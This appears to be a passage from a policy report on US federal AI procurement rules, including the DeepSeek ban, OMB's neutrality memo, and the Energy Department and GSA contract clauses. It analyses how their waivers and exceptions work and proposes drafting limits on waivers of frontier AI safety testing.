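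Congress told the Secretary only to "consider issuing" guidance against AI from a wider group of companies, including those based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, those on certain government blacklists, and those under the four countries' influence. The ban on contractors covers their AI only if the Secretary finds that it poses a national security risk and issues the guidance. Without the guidance, contractors need no waiver under this section to use another Chinese model, even one as risky as DeepSeek's. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises the section as banning systems from the four countries outright, which goes further than the statute.

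The Secretary may waive the ban "on a case-by-case basis" after determining that a waiver is necessary for one of four purposes:

- scientifically valid research
- "evaluation, training, testing, or other analysis needed for national security"
- "counter terrorism, counterintelligence, or other operational military activities supporting national security"
- "fulfilling mission critical functions"

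The research and testing grounds are easy to defend, because analysts can't look for hidden flaws in a DeepSeek model without running it. The other two grounds cover most of what the Pentagon does. Waivers must be decided case by case, which seems to rule out one like the Pentagon's Section 889 waiver, which covered whole categories of products. But Congress did not define a case, so one case could be a single laptop or an entire intelligence programme.

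The word "necessary" should also limit waivers somewhat, since a commander who already has a good American model would struggle to explain why only DeepSeek would work. However, the Secretary does not have to find that no viable alternative exists, as the Pentagon's chief information officer had to before exempting anyone from the removal of Claude. The waiver subsection also sets no end date and requires no report to Congress. Its one safeguard is that the Secretary must take whatever steps "the Secretary considers necessary" to reduce the risks. Congress could have written tighter terms, as it did in the same act when it put a time limit on waivers of the biotechnology ban.

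If the Pentagon publishes a count of these waivers, it will need to break it down by the grounds for each waiver. One waiver for a system that chooses targets would be much more worrying than twenty for laboratories testing DeepSeek for weaknesses, which would be a sign that the ban is working as Congress intended. A low count would not prove much, because several American companies sell competing models to the Pentagon and few units have a reason to ask for DeepSeek.

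Sellers may find it easier to avoid this ban by reclassifying a model than by getting a waiver. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so an American company can retrain a DeepSeek model and sell it under another name. Section 1532 covers "successor" AI developed by DeepSeek, but it does not specify whether that includes a model retrained by someone else. A seller that decided it didn't would have no reason to request a waiver.

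### OMB's rule on "unbiased AI"

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, applies to civilian agencies and the military departments. It implements the July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Since 11 December 2025, agencies buying a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have had to include contract terms on two principles. The model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must be politically neutral by default.

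Compliance is mostly paperwork. An agency has to request the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. It may ask for more, such as bias test results, if the planned use seems to justify it. The terms should be "material", so that the agency can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation.

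M-26-04 does not provide for waivers, perhaps partly because it requires little that a large developer doesn't already have and lets agencies decide how much more to request. OMB also tells agencies to consider that a reseller may know less about a model than its developer does. A contracting officer with a reluctant supplier can often settle for the minimum. If OMB had required every model to pass a fixed test, agencies would have needed a formal way to buy one that had not passed.

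The exceptions are more important than the waivers. OMB's memo M-26-04 does not apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes computer systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. An Army chatbot that answers questions about payroll would normally be covered, but a model that helps commanders plan strikes would not. OMB encourages but does not require agencies to apply the rule to these systems where practicable.

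This exception probably does little harm in a neutrality rule, because users are unlikely to ask a missile-tracking system political questions. It would do far more harm in an AI safety condition, because it would exempt some of the most powerful models and most dangerous uses before any official had to consider a waiver.

OMB says that other policies govern AI in these systems. Its examples are the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. OMB does not list the Biden administration's October 2024 framework for AI in national security, but the list is not meant to be complete, so the omission alone does not mean the framework has lapsed.

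The contract requirements also don't cover free open-source models. An agency that downloads one may have no seller to hold to a contract clause. OMB still wants agencies to check the model before they use it. A safety condition would face the same problem, although the agency or a government laboratory could test the model.

Another exception covers AI that a contractor chooses to use for its own administration. For example, a construction firm that uses a chatbot to tidy up its meeting notes does not have to prove that the chatbot is politically neutral. The exception does not apply if the contract requires AI or the contractor needs it to do the contracted work.

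M-26-04 also expires in December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. An AI safety condition with the same expiry clause would lapse for every supplier at once if the director did nothing.

### How the Energy Department applies the rule

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Eight weeks after that deadline, the Department of Energy issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers that goes well beyond OMB's minimum. Before the department requests bids, staff must assess the AI's likely effects on matters such as privacy, civil rights and security. If the AI is high-impact, the chief AI officer must agree in writing before the department awards the contract, and lawyers and cybersecurity staff must also review it.

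The department also wrote a contract clause that requires suppliers to test their AI for bias, describe its known weaknesses, check every year that it still complies, and give advance notice of changes likely to affect its safety. If the department asks, suppliers must also describe their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The letter separately requires tests of accuracy, bias, security and robustness before the AI goes into operation.

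The letter has no waiver procedure, but its scope is less clear than OMB's. One passage applies it to purchases in which AI is a "predominant function". Under a later passage, officers are to use the clause whenever they buy an AI service that includes a large language model. The clause's own instructions mention only certain services, such as information technology and engineering. A maintenance database with a built-in chatbot might be covered by the later passage but not the first.

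An officer who wants less paperwork can therefore choose the narrower reading. The letter requires the officer to record whether a purchase includes AI, which gives auditors a starting point. But an officer could truthfully record that the database contains AI and still omit the clause because AI is not the database's main function.

The Department of Energy has excluded all its management and operating contracts from the policy for now. Companies and universities run most of the national laboratories under these contracts. They include Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, where the department relabelled AI uses or granted them waivers under M-25-21. The department said the policy was hard to apply to research and promised more guidance. That is a fair reason for delay, but the department is most likely to use advanced AI at these laboratories.

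The department also has discretion over enforcement. If a supplier breaks the clause, the department may send a notice and set a deadline for fixing the problem. If the supplier fails to fix it, the department may withhold payment, suspend the AI or end the contract. At each stage, the department can choose to do nothing, and a count of waivers would not include breaches it ignored.

### GSA's AI clause

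GSA took much longer to settle its terms, and industry influenced them heavily. It published a first draft in March 2026 and a second in June, and announced the final version on 28 September, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation from its own purchasing regulation, which let contracting officers use it immediately. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and formal rulemaking is to follow.

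GSA's AI contract clause mainly protects government data. It applies when an agency buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause is "self-deleting" in some cases, which means it can be in a contract but have no effect, for example if only the contractor's internal systems use the model.

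If an agency buys accounting software with a chatbot that it doesn't need and no employee opens, the clause would not apply to the chatbot. If an employee later pasted budget figures into the chatbot, the clause presumably would apply, but the agency might not notice the change. An automatic exception avoids pointless waivers, but it also removes the written decision that a waiver would produce.

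GSA's final clause can also cover software that Energy's letter may exempt. Energy gives Microsoft Office as an example of common software that may be exempt because AI is only a minor part of it. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA's clause expressly includes document and productivity tools with AI features.

#### What changed after companies objected

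The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contracting officers to insert the clause in all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". By June, GSA had narrowed the clause to large language models, a change reflected in its new title, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The clause would no longer cover an image-recognition system with no language model. GSA also replaced a ban on foreign AI with a preference for American companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

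Another deleted term bears directly on safety. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) notes that the June draft dropped the first draft's ban on AI systems refusing requests because of their developers' own policies. Developers use such policies to stop their models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, among other things. The ban could have required a developer to remove a safeguard in order to sell to the government.

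The June draft still drew more than 75 comments. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised serious objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, proposed a less drastic limit in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It asked GSA to require contracting officers to document a finding before inserting the clause. Officers would then have to justify including the clause, when they usually have to justify leaving a clause out. Busy officers would often omit it because that is easier, and these omissions would not appear in a count of waivers.

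GSA made several changes in the final version:

- The clause applies only when the government is buying AI, and normally not to tools that contractors use internally, although an officer can still bring such tools in.
- Suppliers must make "reasonable efforts" to keep answers factual, and most references to "unbiased AI principles" are gone.
- Subcontractors have to comply only if they handle government data.
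- Prime contractors do not have to pass the rules on foreign control down to suppliers of fully open models. Models that publish only their weights do not get this exception.
- If the government ends a contract because of a supplier's breach, the supplier's liability for removing the AI is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order.

Companies that win exceptions during drafting don't need waivers later. If few companies ask to be exempted from the clause after these changes, that will be partly because GSA had already removed parts of it. Some of the changes clearly improved the rule, since it makes little sense to impose data-protection duties on a subcontractor that never sees the data.

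The government also gained some power in the final version, which lets it suspend a model "at any time". The June draft let it suspend a model until the supplier had fixed its performance problems. The government may also run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this last term could mean very different things to different people.

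A vague standard gives officials discretion that resembles a waiver. Without formally exempting anyone, they can overlook answers from a model they like and object to similar answers from a company they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text still left officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor", but less than the earlier drafts did.

Contracting officers decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts, but leaving it out of new ones would probably count as a further deviation. The April version of the memorandum that now contains the clause told staff they "must follow" GSA's deviation text instead of the published regulation (GSA, 2026). But GSA can rescind the clause as quickly as it adopted it until it finishes formal rulemaking.

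### The rules side by side

| | DeepSeek ban | OMB's neutrality rule | Energy Department letter | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Memorandum under an executive order | Department policy carrying out OMB's rule | Class deviation from GSA's regulation |
| What it requires | No DeepSeek or High Flyer AI in Pentagon systems or contract work | Contract terms on truthfulness and neutrality, plus basic documents | The same, plus bias tests and yearly checks | Protection of government data, plus notice of weaker safeguards |
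| Who may waive it | Secretary of Defense | No waiver provision | No waiver provision | The contracting officer decides whether to add it to existing contracts |
| On what ground | Research, testing, military operations or mission-critical functions | None | None | The officer's discretion |
| For how long | No limit on waivers | No waivers, but the rule lapses in December 2027 unless extended | No waivers; the letter lasts until replaced or cancelled | The clause lasts until GSA rescinds it or makes it a regulation |
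| Reporting | No report to Congress required in the waiver terms | No waivers to report | No waivers to report | Suppliers report material breaches within 72 hours |

The only rule that Congress wrote has the loosest waiver terms. A single official can suspend it indefinitely in a given case. No official can waive OMB's rule for a favoured supplier, but it will expire in 2027 unless it is extended.

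### Is safety testing a contract condition yet?

These rules already contain parts of an AI safety condition. GSA's clause requires a supplier to report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. Such a report could warn an agency that an update has made a model more willing to help with a cyberattack. The Department of Energy can ask about red-teaming and requires some testing before use.

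None of these rules requires frontier safety testing. The Energy Department's tests check whether a system is accurate, fair, secure and reliable, but a model could pass them all and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. GSA's clause lets the government assess a model's safety but doesn't require it to do so before buying the model. Officials need no waiver to skip the assessment, so an absence of waivers wouldn't show that any model had been tested.

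The fiscal 2026 defence act may still lead to a requirement. Section 1533 orders the Pentagon to set up a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI, including testing procedures and security requirements for the AI it buys. Other sections call for security requirements in AI purchasing and, for the intelligence agencies, testing standards that cover safety. According to the Congressional Research Service, these sections direct agencies to develop policies and standards. A developer that skips a test will need a waiver only if those policies are written into suppliers' contracts.

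As of early December 2026, no published federal rule appeared to make frontier safety testing a general condition of selling AI to the government. Section 1532 is about where a model comes from, OMB's rule is mainly about neutrality, and GSA's clause is mostly about data. A waiver of any of them would be some evidence of how agencies treat AI suppliers, but little evidence of whether they would buy a model that had skipped a test for dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's reviews are voluntary, so a developer can decline one without a waiver.

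## Which drafting choices would limit waivers of AI safety requirements?

A well-drafted waiver clause would let a military command use an untested AI model in an emergency, but only for a few weeks and while testing continues. The most useful choices are probably to put the safety requirement in a statute and to let officials waive only a named test for a named use, though no wording can make an unwilling administration enforce the requirement.

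### What the rule covers and where Congress puts it

A condition in a statute is the hardest kind to drop, because agencies can't deviate from it and OMB can't withdraw it by memorandum. The statute would have to state explicitly that it covers commercial products, national security systems and other transaction agreements, because current rules often don't cover them.

The drawback of setting requirements in statute is that AI tests go out of date quickly and Congress may take years to amend a law. Congress can write the duty to test and the waiver terms into the statute and leave the choice of tests to government evaluators. It did something similar in section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which orders the Pentagon to write an assessment framework but sets no performance thresholds. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, finds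 this understandable but objects that Congress left key terms undefined.

The statute also has to define which AI it covers so that buyers can't easily get around it by relabelling a product. The "principal basis" test in M-25-21 depends on how an agency describes its use of AI. An amendment that Representative Bob Latta drafted in June, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), instead defines AI security risks by what the AI could do, such as substantially helping someone to develop a biological or cyber weapon. A frontier model would still have those abilities if a customs agency bought it as part of a "shipping-data service".

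Nobody knows whether a new model can help build a weapon until someone tests it. Congress would therefore need a trigger that officials can check before testing, such as the amount of computing power used to train the model. The trigger should also cover retrained versions of a model. The DeepSeek ban leaves unclear whether it covers them.

The number of users is a poor trigger for safety requirements. Section 1533 requires assessments only of AI systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, so a command could avoid an assessment by limiting a system to 490 users. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. A trigger based on a model's abilities would cover too much, including harmless uses such as a payroll chatbot built on a frontier model. But evaluators would need to test each model only once, however many agencies bought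 it, so the extra work should be modest.

### What an official may waive, and on what ground

A waiver ground as broad as "the national security interests of the United States" can cover nearly any military purchase, as the Pentagon's Section 889 waiver showed. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses a somewhat narrower ground, letting the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the usual senior review for an "urgent military need".

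Congress has defined waiver authority more precisely elsewhere. Barron and Rakoff cite a law on commercial activities that provide cover for intelligence work abroad. The law lets the Secretary of Defense waive certain rules if compliance would create "an unacceptable risk of compromise of an authorized intelligence activity", and only as far as necessary to prevent that risk.

A comparable ground for waiving an AI test would be that a specific operation would probably fail without the model and that no tested model could do the work. The order to remove Claude had a similar condition on alternatives. A narrow ground may not cover an unforeseen emergency. Officials can also stretch it under pressure, as the 60-day Jones Act waiver during the Iran war suggests.

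Congress can also limit how much of the condition an official may waive. M-25-21 lets a chief AI officer waive one safeguard and keep the rest, as the Energy Department did for a tool at Los Alamos. A statute can go further and list duties that nobody may waive. The No Child Left Behind Act let the education secretary waive some of its central provisions but listed ten kinds of requirement, including civil rights rules, that the secretary could not waive.

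In an AI condition, incident reporting should be on that list, because a command using an untested model especially needs to hear about problems elsewhere. Splitting the condition into separate duties makes the contract longer and requires the official to understand the tests well enough to judge which one the agency can do without.

The official should also be outside the office that wants the model, as the DNI was for the Pentagon's Section 889 waiver. Seniority alone does not ensure this, because a defence secretary is very senior but is also responsible for the operation that would use the model.

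GSA sends AI waiver requests to both its chief AI officer and a board of senior officials, according to Langevin. But the chief AI officer co-chairs the board, so the board's view is not fully independent of the officer's.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic testing of weapons, would be a better choice. The Director would need time to learn about the operation, and might be too cautious, because people would blame the Director if a model proved dangerous but probably not if a mission went badly without it.

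### How long the waiver lasts

A waiver needs a limit on renewals as well as an end date. The Pentagon's Section 889 waiver ended on schedule, but USAID's grew from two years to eight. Under No Child Left Behind, waivers lasted up to four years, and the education secretary could extend one only after finding that it had been effective.

Four years is far too long for AI, so a waiver could instead end when evaluators finish the test or after 60 days, whichever comes first. If the evaluators fell behind, a command could lose the model during an operation. One short renewal, available only if testing was under way, would cover most delays.

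Meanwhile, the agency can reduce the risk by keeping the model on an isolated network, stopping it from running code, and logging everything it does. The clause should require these safeguards, much as the specialty-metals law requires a plan for future compliance.

Such safeguards cost money and can remove much of the new model's appeal. An AI agent that can't run code or reach other systems may be no more useful than an older, tested model, in which case the command should use the older one.

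### Who finds out

*Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), a study of how agencies lift legal obligations, examined random samples of 75 statutory and 75 regulatory provisions that let agencies grant waivers or similar relief to businesses. Only 15% of the statutory provisions and 20% of the regulatory ones contained any disclosure requirement. Agencies published lists of recipients for at most a fifth of the provisions. The study recommends that all agencies keep such lists online.

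Agencies have little incentive to publish their waivers. An agency that fails to publish a regulation generally can't enforce it, but a waiver works even if nobody outside the agency hears of it. Congress can create an incentive by making publication a condition of the waiver. The REAL ID Act of 2005, for example, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive laws that would slow the building of a border fence, but each waiver takes effect only when the Secretary publishes it in the Federal Register.

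A military register would need a classified annex. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, as Basumallik and colleagues describe it, has a workable format. When the Pentagon waives its directive on autonomous weapons, it must send the defence committees an unclassified notice giving the reason, the technology and the expected duration, and it may put further details in a classified annex.

Those notices go to Congress, not to the public. An amendment by Representative Valerie Foushee, also posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would require the Pentagon to publish an unclassified summary of a report on military AI within 30 days of sending it to Congress. Congress could require the same for waivers.

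A register should also list renewals, refusals, and any standing exemptions, the last of which the Buy American website largely omitted. However, an adversary could learn from a published entry that a particular command depends on a model whose testing is incomplete.

Section 1061 gives the Pentagon 30 days after granting a waiver to report it to Congress, and a short operation could be over by then. Advance notice gives the committees a chance to object, but a 15-day notice period would be too long if a model were needed within ten days. As a compromise, the specialty-metals law requires advance notice except in urgent cases, when notice can follow within seven days. Even prompt notice achieves little if the committees receive so many notices that they stop reading them.

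### One request under two clauses

Suppose a law bars agencies from using a frontier model until government evaluators have tested it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The law also requires suppliers to keep the model secure and report incidents. A military command preparing to evacuate civilians from a war zone wants a new model, N, in ten days to sort intercepted messages. N has passed the biological tests, but evaluators need five more weeks for the cyber test.

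A weak waiver clause could be a single sentence:

> The Secretary of Defense may waive this section if the Secretary determines that a waiver is in the national security interests of the United States.

A strong one needs more detail:

> (a) The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may waive one test of one model for one named use, and may not delegate the decision. The Director must first find in writing that a specific operation would probably fail without the model and that no tested model could do the work.
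>
> (b) The waiver takes effect when the Director notifies the defence committees. It ends when evaluators finish the test or after 60 days, whichever comes first. The Director may renew it once, for 30 days, if testing is under way.
>
> (c) During the waiver, evaluators must continue the test, and the command must keep the model on an isolated network and log its use.
>
> (d) Nobody may waive the duties to secure the model and report incidents.
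>
> (e) Within 30 days of granting or refusing a waiver, the Director must publish the model's name, the test, the reason and any end date. The Director may send classified details to the committees in an annex instead.

Under the weak clause, the command's staff write a one-page request on day 1. They argue, correctly, that the evacuation serves national security and that N would help. The Secretary has delegated these decisions, which the clause doesn't forbid, and a deputy signs the waiver on day 3. It covers the whole section, so the supplier no longer has to report incidents or meet the security requirements. By day 10 the command is running N on its main network.

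The evacuation ends on day 30, but the waiver continues. N's developer might withdraw from the cyber test if its only reason for taking part was to sell to the military. Other commands hear that N has approval and ask for their own waivers. If N is good at breaking into networks, the command may first learn this from an incident on its own systems.

Under the strong clause, the command has to name the evacuation and describe the work it wants N to do. The Director asks whether a tested model could do the work instead, so between days 2 and 4 the command tries two tested models on old messages. If one works well enough, the Director refuses the waiver and the command uses that model, possibly before day 10.

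Suppose instead that neither tested model understands the local dialect. On day 6 the Director waives the cyber test for this use and notifies the committees. Technicians spend four days installing N on an isolated network, and the command starts using it on day 10. The supplier still has to report incidents. By day 36 the Director has published the waiver, with the location and the dialect given only in the classified annex.

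Evaluators finish the cyber test on day 35, and the waiver ends. If N passes, the command can keep using it under the ordinary rules. If N fails, the command must stop, but the evacuation is over by then.

The command gets N on day 10 under either clause. The strong clause requires the command to do a few days of staff work and use an isolated network, but under it the testing continues and the waiver ends.

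The example assumes a conscientious Director. A careless one could accept the command's claim about the dialect without asking for a trial, and a careful Secretary could add the same safeguards under the weak clause. But the strong clause leaves a written finding that an auditor can later compare with the trial results.

### The case for broad waiver power

Barron and Rakoff argue that broad waivers help keep laws up to date when Congress is too divided to amend them. This is a serious argument in the case of AI. Under section 1533, the Pentagon's assessment framework is not due until June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems not until January 2028. Developers release new frontier models many times a year, so a test designed in 2027 could be useless by 2029.

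A broad waiver power would let officials skip good tests as well as outdated ones. Congress could instead let evaluators replace an old test with one that is at least as demanding. Similarly, the Affordable Care Act lets a state get a waiver from parts of the law only if the state's own plan provides coverage "at least as comprehensive" as the law requires.

Supporters of broad waivers also commonly cite military competition. In a January 2026 memorandum quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If a rival's forces adopted each new model within days while American forces waited weeks for tests, the cumulative delays could become a real disadvantage.

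The better remedies are more evaluators, faster decisions and several tested models to choose from. Moving fast also has military risks, since an adversary may exploit flaws that testing would have caught. Section 1513 of the same defence act requires the Pentagon to weigh these risks against those of delay when it sets security requirements for AI contractors. Still, a strict clause would sometimes be a disadvantage for the military, because a commander who wanted a slightly better model for everyday work would have to wait for the tests.

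Some emergencies leave no time to compare models. If a base comes under attack, even the strong clause above could be too slow, because the Director must make a written finding before the command can use N. Congress could let a commander use an untested model for 72 hours while the Director decides. Congress would have to keep that period short and forbid repeat use, or commands would rely on the exception for ordinary purchases.

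Barron and Rakoff think an agency that waives a major requirement should normally explain why the waiver serves the law's purposes better than following the law as written, and they do not accept a change of administration as a sufficient reason. They call the REAL ID Act's waiver power "bad statutory design". The Secretary of Homeland Security used it to set aside more than 30 laws without having to explain those decisions.

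Barron and Rakoff want Congress to say explicitly when a waiver may serve a different purpose from the law's. Most waivers of AI tests would have difficulty meeting that standard, because skipping a safety test to save time serves military speed, while the law's purpose is safety. Congress could state that purpose explicitly by defining the ground for the waiver.

Coglianese and colleagues are more worried about how little scrutiny waivers get. They found that federal law contains about one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. This is a crude measure, because a single waiver provision can go unused or excuse thousands of companies.

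Their evidence on procedure is stronger. An agency that wants to impose a new rule usually has to publish a proposal and take comments, and the White House reviews the most expensive rules. But they describe the procedures required for individual waivers as "virtually nonexistent". A company can gain a great deal from a waiver, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it. EPA excused dozens of oil refineries from renewable fuel requirements, and the public found out only because someone leaked the news to the press.

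The study covers waivers for regulated businesses. The imbalance could be worse in government purchasing, because the agency granting the waiver often wants the product. The agency gets the new model immediately, while a skipped test may harm people outside the agency.

National Affairs' *Government by Waiver* argues more broadly that the power to grant exemptions makes companies dependent on officials' goodwill. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a practical concern for AI developers. An official who can excuse one developer from an expensive test while requiring it of a rival can use that power to win concessions on unrelated matters. A clause that limits waivers to a specific operation leaves less room for such bargaining.

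### Proposals for AI waiver terms

Of the main proposals from 2025 and 2026, the closest to this topic set limits on how the military uses AI. None of the main proposals addresses waivers of a test that suppliers must pass to sell it.

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. According to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), the bill would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, spy on Americans or kill without human authorisation. The Secretary of Defense could waive only the limits on autonomous killing. The Secretary could not delegate that decision, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026).

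Each waiver under *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* would cover one system for up to a year. The Secretary would have to certify that the circumstances were extraordinary and that the system made no more errors than trained human operators under equivalent conditions, according to Congress Docket. Congressional committees would receive notice of the waiver within five days. The bill's text, published by the U.S. Congress, requires the notice to state how long the Secretary expects the waiver to last.

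The condition on errors is well designed, because the Pentagon can't meet it without testing the system. But human error rates are hard to establish, and according to Congress.wiki, a high or poorly defined human rate could let risky systems through. The Secretary could also renew the waiver each year, with no stated limit. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that Slotkin expected the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act to include her bill.

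Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill uses approvals instead of waivers. An under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to give written approval before the military used AI for nuclear weapons, lethal targeting, domestic surveillance or cyber operations. The approval process would include realistic operational testing and 15 days' advance notice to the defence committees, according to her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026).

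Requiring an official to approve each covered use makes it harder for a use to go ahead without anyone taking responsibility. But officials would have to sign for well-tested uses too, so signing could become routine. A waiver draws more attention because it marks an exception.

A draft bill from Senator Ted Cruz would make waivers easier to get by letting AI companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules while they try out new products, according to Nextgov's *Draft bill from Ted Cruz would establish a federal AI sandbox* (2025). Reviewers would consider risks to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive practices. The draft concerns regulation in general, not government purchasing. It would require the government to publish the review criteria, which would make it more open than many existing waiver programmes.

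### What drafting cannot do

A later Congress can loosen any of these terms, as it did for specialty metals in 2024. Congress passes a defence act almost every year, and both supporters and opponents of a safety condition can try to use it to change the condition.

Tightening a waiver power is harder than loosening it, because a president who wants to keep the power can veto a bill to limit it, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. Diedrich (2026) calls the difficulty of taking back delegated power "the retrieval problem". Congress can partly avoid it by giving the waiver power an expiry date, as it did with agency heads' waiver power under Section 889. If Congress then does nothing, the power to waive the condition lapses and the condition stays. However, a deadlocked Congress could leave the military with no lawful waiver in a real emergency.

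An administration that dislikes the condition may not need waivers. EPA and NASA missed the April 2026 deadline for AI safeguards without reporting any waivers. A president could also appoint a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation who approves every request, or leave the evaluators so short of staff that commands routinely cite the resulting delays as grounds for waivers.

Courts are unlikely to do much to stop agencies from waiving requirements or declining to enforce them. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, courts generally presume that they can't review an agency's choice not to enforce a rule in an individual case. Waivers are more open to review, but the person suing must usually show a concrete injury of their own. A member of the public could rarely show such an injury from an untested model on a military network.

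Judges also tend to defer when Congress has given an official wide discretion. Coglianese and colleagues describe a case in which a district court refused to review waivers of about two dozen laws for the border wall. Kitchen, a legal scholar, calls waiver powers a form of "negative lawmaking" and has argued for stricter constitutional limits on them, but lower courts have upheld even the power to waive laws for the border wall.

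A competing developer has a better chance in court because it could point to a specific loss if it paid for the tests and then lost a contract to a company with a waiver. Congress could state in the law that such a developer may challenge the waiver. A court could then check whether the Director had made the required findings, even if it deferred to the military on whether the operation needed the model.

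Secrecy is harder to deal with because an agency could put most of the useful information in a classified annex, and few people in Congress would have both the clearance and the technical knowledge to judge it. Agencies can also be reticent about unclassified information. Langevin listed the existing AI waivers of both Homeland Security and GSA as "undisclosed".

Congress could also require an inspector general with the right clearances to audit a random sample of AI purchases each year, including those with no waiver on file. The inspector general could publish the number of untested models in the sample even if their names and uses stayed secret.
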